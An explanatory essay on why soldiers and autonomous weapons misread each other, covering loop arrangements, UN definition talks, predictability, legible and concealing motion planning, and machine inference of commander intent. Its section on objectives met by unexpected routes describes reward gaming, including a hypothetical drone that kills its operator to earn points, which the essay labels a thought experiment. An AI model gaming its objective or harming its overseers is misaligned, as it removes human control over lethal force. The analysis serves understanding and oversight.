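# Why humans and autonomous weapons struggle to understand each other

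## What people and autonomous weapons need to know about each other

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or plans for a person to accept or reject. Some weapons in use today are close to the boundary between the two. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, already use artificial intelligence to help recognise targets, though a person usually approves the attack.

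Soldiers who work with autonomous weapons often cannot tell why a weapon acted as it did or what it will do next. The weapon also has only partial evidence of what the people in charge want. Opacity is the general term for an observer's inability to explain or predict the actions of a person or machine.

### The lieutenant at the bridge

Suppose a lieutenant orders four armed drones and two armed ground robots to watch a bridge and stop enemy vehicles. The drones take up posts around the bridge and the robots park at either end. Twenty minutes later, one drone leaves its post and flies towards a line of trees. The lieutenant's screen doesn't show why. The drone's battery may be low, jamming may have cut off satellite positioning, or it may have detected something warm among the trees. It may also have picked up a habit in training that nobody noticed.

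While the lieutenant puzzles over the drone, a truck comes up the road. One of the ground robots classifies it as an enemy vehicle and sends the lieutenant a picture and a proposal to fire. The lieutenant does not answer. A sergeant standing nearby could probably guess why by looking at the lieutenant, but the robot has only a message log, a clock and the words of the original order. The silence could mean that the robot should go ahead as ordered, that the lieutenant has not seen the picture or has doubts about it, or that the radio link is down.

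The drone example shows people failing to read a machine, and the lieutenant's silence shows a machine failing to read a person. *All Boxes Are Black* (aelkus, 2020) treats the two failures as having the same structure. A person who studies a machine from the outside is also feeding it inputs, and to the machine, the person is the black box, whose inner workings are hidden. The symmetry is limited, since an engineer can pull the drone's logs that evening, but the robot has no comparable way to inspect the lieutenant. The two failures can also make each other worse. The lieutenant is silent partly because the drone has taken up the lieutenant's attention, and the robot then has to treat that silence as evidence about the truck.

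### From sensing to firing

Several steps lie between the truck's appearance and a shot. Cameras, thermal imagers or radar collect raw signals. Software detects an object on the road, classifies it as a truck and then identifies it as an enemy truck, which is much harder if both armies and the local farmers drive the same model. The software tracks the truck as it moves. The next steps are selecting this truck as the target from everything in view, deciding to engage it, releasing the weapon and checking what the shot did. A person or a program can carry out any of these steps. Early mistakes carry through to later steps, so if the software has mistaken a farmer's truck for an army one, accurate aiming makes the weapon more likely to hit the farmer.

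The early steps may run on identical software in a decision-support system and in an autonomous weapon. The two differ in whether a person or the machine decides to attack a proposed target. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), considers a weapon system that uses machine learning to detect a target and identify its type, then leaves the operator to decide whether to engage. The study concludes that such a system has some autonomous functions but is not autonomous as a whole. At the bridge, then, a single change of settings could turn the ground robot from decision support into an autonomous weapon, and someone watching from the far bank could not tell which it was.

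Military writers describe the person's place in this chain by its relation to a "loop", and Bode sets out the usual three positions. A human in the loop has to authorise each release of force. A human on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets by itself, and may have only limited time to veto an attack. When the human is out of the loop (Bode writes "off"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

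The effect of the lieutenant's silence depends on the arrangement. In the loop, silence means the robot holds fire. On the loop, silence lets the attack go ahead when the veto period ends. Out of the loop, silence has no effect because the robot doesn't request approval. A fixed rule determines what the software does next, but not what the lieutenant wanted. Under a veto rule, silence counts as approval even if the lieutenant never saw the picture.

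A person in the loop doesn't guarantee much control either. Bode warns that this person's presence can be reassuring but have little effect on the decision, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. People can also exercise control in other ways, some of them before the weapon is used. Puscas, drawing on a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists limits on the weapon itself (such as the types of target it may attack), limits on where it operates, and supervision during use. The lieutenant could restrict the robots to attacking tanks, or to the road within 200 metres of the bridge, and would then have less to supervise.

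Governments have argued for years about how to define autonomous weapons. The United Nations expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks, listed "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. The chair later restored the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Requiring more functions can mean that fewer weapons meet the definition. ICRC (2026) nonetheless called the resulting text workable and urged states not to weaken it.

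The draft definition probably covers the lieutenant's order. A UN transcript of the talks records an explanation that a weapon still falls under the definition when it is given a category of targets and determines which objects in that category to attack. "Enemy vehicles" is such a category. The definition is not in any treaty, however. In November 2026 the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate one, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States.

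### Written rules and learned policies

Autonomy is different from intelligence, though the two are easy to confuse. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to determine the best course of action. A ground robot that fires at anything warm and heavier than two tonnes has a lot of autonomy over firing but almost no intelligence. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and people decide how much to grant.

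The lieutenant's difficulty with the drone depends a good deal on how its makers produced its behaviour. If programmers wrote its rules by hand, they might have specified that it returns to base when its battery falls below 20 per cent, or climbs when it loses sight of the road. Anyone with the rulebook can look up why the drone left. Engineers can instead train the drone by running it through many simulated missions, scoring each one, and letting an algorithm adjust the numbers inside a neural network until the scores improve. The result is a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that no programmer wrote down. It consists of a very large set of numbers and contains no written instruction for when to leave the post.

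Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable* describes a trade-off between predictability and the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Algorithms that follow explicit rules are highly predictable but fail on problems their programmers did not prepare for, while algorithms trained on messy real-world data cope better but surprise people more. This seems right as a tendency, though a few thousand hand-written rules can also interact in ways that surprise the people who wrote them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of large language models in military decision-making, uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of anticipating what an AI system will do, even when it is functioning as designed.

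### Predictability and understandability

A lieutenant whose drone has left wants to know what it will do next and why it left. These are questions of predictability and understandability, the subjects of *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), which UNIDIR published in September. Its basic demand is that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), a press release, explained that the study was needed because diplomats had made both terms central to their talks on autonomous weapons while it remained unclear what either meant.

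Predictability is how well someone can foresee what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. A system can have either one without the other.

Being able to predict what a drone will do is different from understanding why it does it. If a drone leaves its post every evening at dusk, goes to the trees for four minutes and comes back, a lieutenant can plan around it after two weeks, even though nobody knows why it does this. A second drone has one simple written rule, which makes it land whenever the wind passes 40 kilometres an hour. The lieutenant understands that drone completely, but on a gusty day still cannot say whether it will be in the air five minutes from now, because the wind is hard to predict.

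People also tend to confuse reliability with predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which collects definitions of terms raised by an international expert panel, points out that a failure can be predictable. A camera that always fails in fog is unreliable, but a lieutenant who knows this can post a human sentry. Being able to predict a system also doesn't mean being able to control it. Puscas lists "directability", the ability to influence the system, as a separate requirement. A lieutenant may foresee exactly what a drone is about to do but have no working radio to stop it.

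Sources disagree about how far users can predict a system in practice without understanding it. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons policy, argues that users need sufficient understanding of a system to keep it predictable. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) agrees that nobody can have complete confidence in how an opaque system will behave, but doubts that technical fixes can wholly solve the problem, since a system that supplies explanations can remain just as opaque in use. It looks instead to training and trust, with people acting as the machines' handlers, much as a dog handler can predict a dog's behavior without knowing how its brain works.

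The example of the dusk drone suggests that each side is partly right. After watching the drone for two weeks, its handlers can forecast what it will do tomorrow evening if conditions stay the same. If the enemy starts jamming, or the unit moves to another river, those observations are of little help, and only someone who knows why the drone goes to the trees can tell whether it still will. So handlers can do without understanding as long as conditions hold steady, but they can't count on that in war.

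Both qualities also vary with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the surroundings, so neither is static or universally measurable, as Spazian and colleagues stress in their summary of the 2020 report. The drone's designer may find its flight to the trees obvious. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists the development of standard metrics for grading the two qualities among the report's recommendations, which fits a little awkwardly with this variation. A grade for the drone alone would leave out the lieutenant, the training and the weather. Any useful metric would have to score a particular system with particular users in a particular setting, which would require a lot of testing.

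### What it means for a machine to have intent

A person's intent is the purpose behind an order or action. A lieutenant who orders "Stop enemy vehicles" may want to keep an enemy column out of the next village, in which case a truck burning in the middle of the bridge is a good result. Or the lieutenant may want to keep the bridge clear because the battalion needs to cross that night, in which case the same truck is a disaster. Human subordinates can refer to the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Engineers would have to encode that statement before a machine could use it.

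A machine's intent is the objective and plan that guide its behaviour. The term doesn't imply that the machine has a mind. The drone's objective might be a score that rises with the length of road its camera can see, and its plan might be a route to a spot with a better view. "The drone intends to go to the trees" then means that its current plan ends at the trees, which an engineer can check. It is sensible to use such language with some care. Puscas observes that engineers use "teaming" with machines as a metaphor, while the principles that governments adopted in 2019 discourage describing weapons in human terms. Puscas worries that such language could make it unclear who is responsible.

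People can find out a machine's intent in this sense in two ways. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, either through its design and operational goals or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. In testimony to Canada's parliament (recorded on openparliament.ca), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly said that a trained system results from optimising an objective, which reveals a lot about what the system is trying to achieve. But he added that people design only how such systems learn, and do not completely design the systems themselves.

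That qualification matters at the bridge. The lieutenant already knows what the drone is for, but not what plan it is following this minute, or whether training gave it the objective its designers intended or one that only looked the same in simulation. If the two objectives differ, the intent described in the design documents will not match the intent implied by the drone's behaviour.

### What each kind of evidence can show

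Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that the same silence can fit several different wishes, but it cannot show how often soldiers and machines run into the problem. In laboratory experiments, researchers can isolate a cause by changing one feature of a display and holding the rest steady, but their volunteers usually face a simulated bridge, and nobody dies if they get it wrong. Researchers can also ask an AI model the same question thousands of times and measure whether its stated reasons match what drove its answer, though the model may differ a good deal from the software in a weapon. Accident investigations deal with real weapons and real deaths, often with recordings and witnesses, but there are few of them and they cover only cases that went wrong. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, warn that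 "black box" AI systems can also hamper inquiries into alleged violations of the laws of war. Reports from current wars are the only direct evidence of how armies use these systems now, but they are the hardest to check. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects military AI to stay highly classified, which makes outside evaluation difficult, and notes that Israel has released little information about how its targeting software in Gaza works. Legal and ethical analysis can establish what commanders ought to know before they use such a weapon, including whether the law requires them to understand it, but finding out what they can actually know requires the other kinds of evidence.

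## Why a machine's actions can look inexplicable

The lieutenant's drone may have flown to the trees for any of several reasons, and the remedy depends on which it was. Retraining the drone won't help if the problem is a sensor feed missing from the lieutenant's screen. This section distinguishes five causes, though more than one can affect the same flight.

### Learned tactics in air combat

To fly an aircraft, a learned policy's neural network multiplies the sensor readings by numbers called weights, feeds the results through further layers of similar arithmetic and moves the controls, many times a second. An engineer could print out the whole calculation behind a left turn, but the pilot still wouldn't understand why the aircraft turned, because nothing in the calculation amounts to a reason such as "the enemy is slow". Researchers have methods for looking inside such networks, but a pilot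 can't use them in the middle of a fight.

The best-known military example is the AlphaDogfight contest of August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, invited eight teams to train programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in guns-only duels. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated duels. It often flew straight at the pilot's aircraft and fired head-on. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so pilots don't practise or expect them.

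The tactic is fairly easy to explain in hindsight. The program had its opponent's exact position at every moment, it could aim more steadily than a person, and nobody would die if the aircraft collided. People worked this out by watching the fights, and could not have done so by inspecting the program's weights. The explanation is also only general, so the pilot could not have used it to predict the program's next move.

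Similar programs have since flown real aircraft. In 2023 the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, flew mock combat against a human-flown F-16, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). Pilots stay aboard the X-62A for safety. In 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for such systems.

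The trials of 2026 went further. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop. In August, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes agents that learned in simulation and now fly the Swedish Gripen E in trials against opponents beyond visual range. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled an uncrewed FQ-44 fighter from the cockpit for the first time, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026).

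These trials establish that the programs can fly and fight, but counting intercepts doesn't measure whether the pilots understood what the programs were doing. In early work at the University of Iowa, DARPA's researchers put sensors in the cockpit of a training jet to record pilots' physical reactions, as a clue to how far they trusted the AI. But a pilot may relax simply because the last twenty manoeuvres ended well, without understanding why the AI made them. A better test of understanding would be to stop a recording of the flight at random moments and ask the pilot what the aircraft will do next, and why. The answers might get worse as the trials advance, because a safety pilot at least feels the aircraft turn, whereas an F-22 pilot directing a separate drone has only a display and a radio link.

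### An objective met by an unexpected route

Engineers have to turn what they want into a score before they can train a machine, and the score may leave something out. Suppose the drone at the bridge earns a point for every minute in which its camera records no enemy vehicle on the bridge. Its designers wanted it to help keep vehicles away, but it can also earn every point by turning its camera towards the trees. If the drone tries this during training, the algorithm will reinforce it. The drone's behaviour makes no sense to the lieutenant, but anyone who had read the scoring rule closely could have predicted it.

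Computer programs found loopholes of this sort long before modern machine learning. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which players design fictional space fleets on a fixed budget. His program, Eurisko, had searched the rules for good designs and favoured a swarm of small, slow, heavily armed ships. Other players thought the fleet absurd, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, and Lenat won again with a new Eurisko fleet that destroyed its own crippled ships so that they would not slow down the rest. An admiral would not want to destroy damaged ships in this way, but the game's rules put no value on the crews.

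A more famous military example is hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding strikes that would have earned it points. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had not run any such simulation. The story illustrates the mechanism, but it is not evidence of how often real weapons fail this way.

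### Data missing from the operator's screen

Sometimes the machine's behaviour would make sense to anyone who had its data. In the X-62A's infrared trials, the agent could turn towards a heat source where someone looking through the canopy would see only empty sky.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied a civilian version of the problem with search-and-rescue drones. When a drone's software detects mist, the drone flies lower and slower so that its camera can still pick out a person on the ground. A distant operator in clear air sees only the drone descending for no apparent reason. The obvious remedy is to show the operator what the drone detected, what it did in response and why.

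Explanations work less well when several drones give them at once. The researchers showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. In a later design, the full explanation appears only when the software's confidence in its decision falls below a set level. This saves attention, but it can also leave out details the operator needs. In one of the recorded missions, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If the software made that mistake with high confidence, the operator would see only the short explanation.

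The lieutenant has the same trouble with eight machines. A screen that explained everything they all did would probably be as hard to follow as one with no explanations.

### Conditions the training did not cover

A machine can also behave sensibly for months and then become baffling when its surroundings change. Engineers call this brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an often rapid decline in performance when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would expect not to matter. Its example is a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. A soldier sees the same truck in both places, but the model may have come to rely on something found with trucks only in the forest, such as the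 dark gap a vehicle makes in the foliage.

More varied training data only partly fixes brittleness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose makers train it on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time engineers fix a fault found in testing, the system does better in Europe but may get worse in the tropics, despite its training there. Nobody notices because nobody tests it in the tropics. This scenario is hypothetical, but brittleness is well documented in civilian AI.

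### Several systems and no single explanation

Suppose a microphone near the bridge picks up an engine, and its software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the sound comes from a tracked vehicle. A second program, which merges reports from many sensors, passes on anything above 50 per cent as "possible armour" and drops the number. A third program picks the nearest drone with enough battery and assigns it to investigate. A fourth plans a route that avoids a known jammer, and the route happens to run over the trees.

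Every program has done what its makers intended. The lieutenant sees a drone heading for some trees with nothing in them, and the drone's log records only that it received a new task. To find out what happened, someone has to compare four logs, perhaps from four companies, and notice that a weak guess became a firm report between the first program and the second. Inspecting any single program wouldn't reveal this. Armies already have the kinds of software that could form such a chain. Among the systems now in use, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both targeting platforms, such as the US military's Project Maven, and software that coordinates drone swarms.

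### Predictable paths and legible paths

People can struggle to tell where a drone is heading, even when it has a simple objective and no faults, because the best routes to two places may look alike at the start. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a mathematical account of this for robots that reach for objects near people. The account applies equally to a drone flying towards one of several places.

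Their account starts from cost, which is whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as distance, time or fuel. A predictable path is the one with the lowest cost, because it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. (This is narrower than predictability in general, which doesn't require anyone to know the goal.) A legible path is one that lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and correctly. To find such a path, the planner needs an estimate of what the observer will infer, and the formula for this is

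P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − remaining cost to G + full cost from start to G) × P(G)

Here G is a possible goal, and P(G), the prior, is how likely the observer thought that goal was before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every goal and scaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. The exponent measures waste by comparing the most efficient journey to G that includes the path so far with the most efficient journey to G from the start. If the robot has wasted nothing on the way to G, the exponent is zero, and each unit of waste divides that goal's weight by about 2.7.

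Suppose a drone is heading for the bridge, but the lieutenant initially thinks it is equally likely to be going to a ford. Both are 10 units away.

| Route | Travelled | Left to bridge | Left to ford | Whole journey to bridge | Probability of bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 73% |
| Bent | 5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11.5 | 92% |

On the direct route, the drone has wasted nothing if it is going to the bridge and 1 unit if it is going to the ford (4 + 7 − 10). The weights are therefore 1 and about 0.37, which makes the bridge 73 per cent likely. On the bent route, the drone swings away from the ford. It has now wasted 1.5 units if it is going to the bridge and 4 if it is going to the ford, so the bridge becomes 92 per cent likely, but the drone has to fly 1.5 units further to get there. The direct route is more predictable and the bent route is more legible, so a planner can't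 always have both.

The percentages depend on the scale of the costs. If every cost in the direct example were twice as large, the same flight would make the bridge 88 per cent likely. Someone has to choose the scale, which is a guess about how strictly the observer expects the drone to be efficient. Planners usually average the probability over the whole path and give more weight to the early part, because it doesn't help the observer if the destination becomes clear only on arrival.

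### When the observer has the wrong costs

All of this assumes that the lieutenant knows what the drone's software penalises. Suppose an enemy radar covers the direct line to the bridge, and the software penalises exposure to radar. The best route to the bridge now runs 5 units towards the ford and then 6.4 units across. At the turning point, a lieutenant who thinks only of distance will see a drone halfway along the best route to the ford, and the formula will wrongly put the ford at 80 per cent. Someone who knew about the radar would realise that the drone's best route to the bridge is 11.4 units long, and would rate the two places as equally likely. The drone has misled its own side even though it is working correctly and following its best route.

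Experiments with people suggest that this is a real weakness. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed volunteers a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a person heading for one of two objects, and scored them on how early and how correctly they named the object. Legible paths scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, while guesses at random moments would have scored 2.5. The formula therefore helped, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Dragan and Srinivasa attributed the small effect mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer, because people had different ideas of what efficient movement looks like for a robot.

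They also found a limit to how much exaggeration helps. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, they bent the path further and further away from the wrong object. People's scores improved at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were much more willing to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. The formula can't capture this reaction, because the cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot has and so cancels out when the observer compares goals. However strange the detour, the probabilities still have to add up to 100 per cent across the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped how far the path may depart from the expected one. The cap probably matters more at the bridge than at a table, because the lieutenant may never have a complete list of places the drone could be going.

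Soldiers could perhaps learn how a machine's planner scores its options by training with it. Dragan and Srinivasa report that familiarity helped in early tests, but with severe limitations, especially when the scoring was less natural to a human eye. That is a bad sign for drones, because people can't see radar exposure or the strength of a radio link. Alternatively, the machine could plan around the observer's mistaken picture of it. Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* that a planner needs a model of the observer's possibly inaccurate model of the robot. In the radar example, the software would have to represent that the lieutenant doesn't know about the radar, then choose a route that looks right to someone who thinks only of distance. They accept that the robot may have to explain itself instead if the observer's model differs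 too much from the robot's own, and they leave those cases out of their method.

### Clear to friends, clear to enemies

There is little reason not to make a factory robot's movements as legible as possible, but in war the enemy may be watching too. A drone that swings wide to show the lieutenant that it is going to the bridge also shows everyone else who can see it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a path reveals its goal and how well it conceals it, and for any one observer the two scores always add up to one. A path therefore cannot inform a friend and mislead an enemy if both see the same movements and have the same expectations.

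Any solution has to exploit a difference between the observers. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) first considers one observer at a time. The observer gets only partial evidence of what the robot does and keeps a list of the goals that still fit. To hide its purpose, the robot follows a plan whose evidence fits at least a chosen number of goals, k. To reveal its purpose, it follows a plan whose evidence fits at most a chosen number, j. For example, a robot building a chair can show that it isn't building a table by picking up the seat before the legs, which a table also has.

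*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) deals with a friend and an enemy who watch at the same time. In its example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Factories A and B hold two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from, and the enemy can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs to consider. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows which pair it is, while the enemy is left with all six. The method guarantees that the enemy is left with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j. If the goals are equally likely and the observers are perfectly rational, the enemy's chance of picking the right goal is no better than 1 in k and the friend's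 is no worse than 1 in j.

This method works only if the planner knows what both the friend and the enemy can sense, and the two must differ. An army can create that difference by giving its own soldiers a codebook or a receiver, but it will seldom know with any confidence what the enemy can sense. The simplest version is an encrypted message, which makes signalling by movement unnecessary as long as the radio works. Even in computer tests with full knowledge of both sides, the method averaged only between 0.24 and 0.36 on the three hardest sets of problems, on a scale where 1 means that the friend knows the goal and the enemy has ruled nothing out.

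Yammanuru and colleagues exploit a different gap between the friend and the enemy, who may be able to see different parts of the ground. In one of their simulations, a straight path scored about 0.44 for clarity to both. A path that crossed the friend's area and skirted the enemy's scored 0.54 for the friend and zero for the enemy, who never saw the robot. When the friend's area lay wholly inside the enemy's, the robot could not cross it unseen by the enemy. The planner could only feint towards a decoy, and clarity to the friend fell from 0.43 to 0.39. The loss was small, but the planner was set to give the friend four times as much weight as the enemy.

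The observers in these simulations were equations rather than people. They had fixed, known fields of view, and the simulations did not model suspicion. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that a real opponent who sees the same feint repeatedly may learn to recognise it, and they suggest switching between decoys and other tricks. At the bridge, this switching would also make the drone harder for the lieutenant to understand, unless someone had explained the feints beforehand.

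## How a machine infers what its commander wants

The ground robot at the bridge has to work out whether the lieutenant meant the order to cover the truck on the road. It has only the order, a log of what the lieutenant has approved and refused, and its makers' assumptions about how people behave.

### What an order leaves out

A human squad could act on the order "Stop enemy vehicles" because the soldiers would already know that an enemy ambulance is an exception, and that they should ask before wrecking a bridge their own battalion may need. In *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder (2017) separates explicit intent, which appears in orders and standing procedures, from implicit intent, the expectations and values that people pick up over years of shared experience. People who share less of this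 background need more explicit orders, and a robot shares hardly any of it. Holder suggests writing the necessary parts down as rules, but warns that preparing the robot could take so much work that the robot is no longer worth having.

Even people with the same training often misread each other. Holder describes a field experiment published by Shattuck in 2000. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and their company commanders wrote their own orders from these. The company commanders then received two pieces of news. One was that something had blocked the company's task, though the larger purpose was still achievable. The other was that the company had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, and 6 of those 17 were poor matches. Pairs who had worked together for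 longer did not do significantly better. Some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant.

This experiment was small, but it gives a useful human baseline. A robot that misread its commander's intent half the time would do about as well as these officers, although it might make much stranger mistakes.

Orders also go out of date and conflict. If the battalion decides to cross the river tonight, the lieutenant's aim changes from stopping vehicles to keeping the bridge clear, and the robot may have to infer this only from a change in the lieutenant's choices. US Army orders also include the intent of the commander two levels up, so the recipient may have to reconcile several purposes. Soldiers are used to ranking such purposes. Holder gives the example of choosing between keeping contact with the enemy and rescuing a wounded comrade when the rescue would endanger more soldiers.

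### Working backwards from choices

When the order doesn't settle the matter, a machine can try to infer the goal from what the person does. The standard model supposes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(action | intent) ∝ exp(b × value of the action under that intent)

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with a given intent takes a given action. The number b measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If b is zero, the person chooses at random, and if b is very large, the person almost always chooses the best action. The formula resembles the one for a person watching a drone's path, except that the machine is now the observer.

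The machine then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it had given each intent by the probability of the action under that intent, then scales the results as in the drone example.

Suppose an operator cancels a strike on a site, and the machine assigns equal probability to two possible intents. An operator who wants to protect civilians would cancel with probability 0.8, and one who wants to save ammunition would cancel with probability 0.7. The machine then offers a cheaper weapon for the same site, and the operator approves it.

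| | Protect civilians | Save ammunition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of cancelling the strike | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Probability after the cancellation | 53% | 47% |
| Chance of approving the cheaper weapon | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability after both choices | 16% | 84% |

The cancellation is weak evidence because it is likely under both intents. Approving the cheaper weapon is much stronger evidence, because a commander worried about civilians would be unlikely to do it. The final weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 16 and 84 per cent.

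Many goals begin with the same actions, so a machine that only watches can stay uncertain for a long time. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot should steer people towards situations in which different goals lead to different choices. The offer of a cheaper weapon does this. Using the method in a weapon is uncomfortable, though, because the choice that reveals the commander's goal may be about a real strike.

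The 84 per cent also depends heavily on guesses. If the operator had only two options each time and the machine's designers assumed twice the consistency (doubling b), the same choices would make "save ammunition" 98 per cent likely. Assuming half the consistency would make it 67 per cent likely. The 0.1 may also be too low, because a cheaper weapon often has a smaller warhead, so an operator who cared about civilians might well approve it. If that probability were 0.5, the two intents would be almost equally likely, at 49 and 51 per cent. The operator's priorities may also have changed between the two decisions, perhaps because the civilians left the site. The calculation cannot account for this, because it treats both choices as evidence about a single, fixed intent.

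### Goals and errors look the same from outside

More data would help with some of these problems, but there is one it can't solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a machine that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not work out what the person wants.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

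When an operator cancels strikes that use a lot of ammunition and approves those that use little, three explanations fit the log of those decisions perfectly. The operator may want to save ammunition and be good at it, may want to waste ammunition but reliably do the opposite, or may want nothing in particular and act out of habit.

A machine can't identify the right account of its commander's goals by choosing the simplest one, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds hardly any length, so an account in which the commander wants to waste ammunition and always gets it wrong is about as simple as the sensible one. Accounts in which the person has no goals, or wants exactly what they do, are among the simplest. A realistic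 account would probably be longer, since it has to specify which mistakes people make and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this point but do not prove it, and their results on simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

If the machine assumes nothing about the person's errors, it can't rule out a large loss. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

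No engineer would seriously design for a lieutenant who wants to waste ammunition, but milder versions of the problem are realistic. An operator may approve a strike because they want it or because they misread the map at the end of a twenty-hour shift, and the log looks the same either way. The formula with b treats mistakes as random, so that they roughly cancel out over time, but people who are tired or have automation bias tend to repeat the same mistake. A machine using the formula will then assign more and more probability to the wrong goal.

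### Assumptions, questions and assistance games

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which people could not have learned from observation alone. Engineers can give a machine similar assumptions, such as that operators do not want to hit their own side, or that they make more mistakes when tired. Rules of engagement help, because they already state some of what a commander should want. But a wrong assumption can make a machine both very confident and badly mistaken.

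A machine that is unsure of its commander's intent can also seek more information. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, points out that an action can be worth taking solely because it reduces uncertainty. The machine may do best to contact the commander, or to move somewhere it can observe them.

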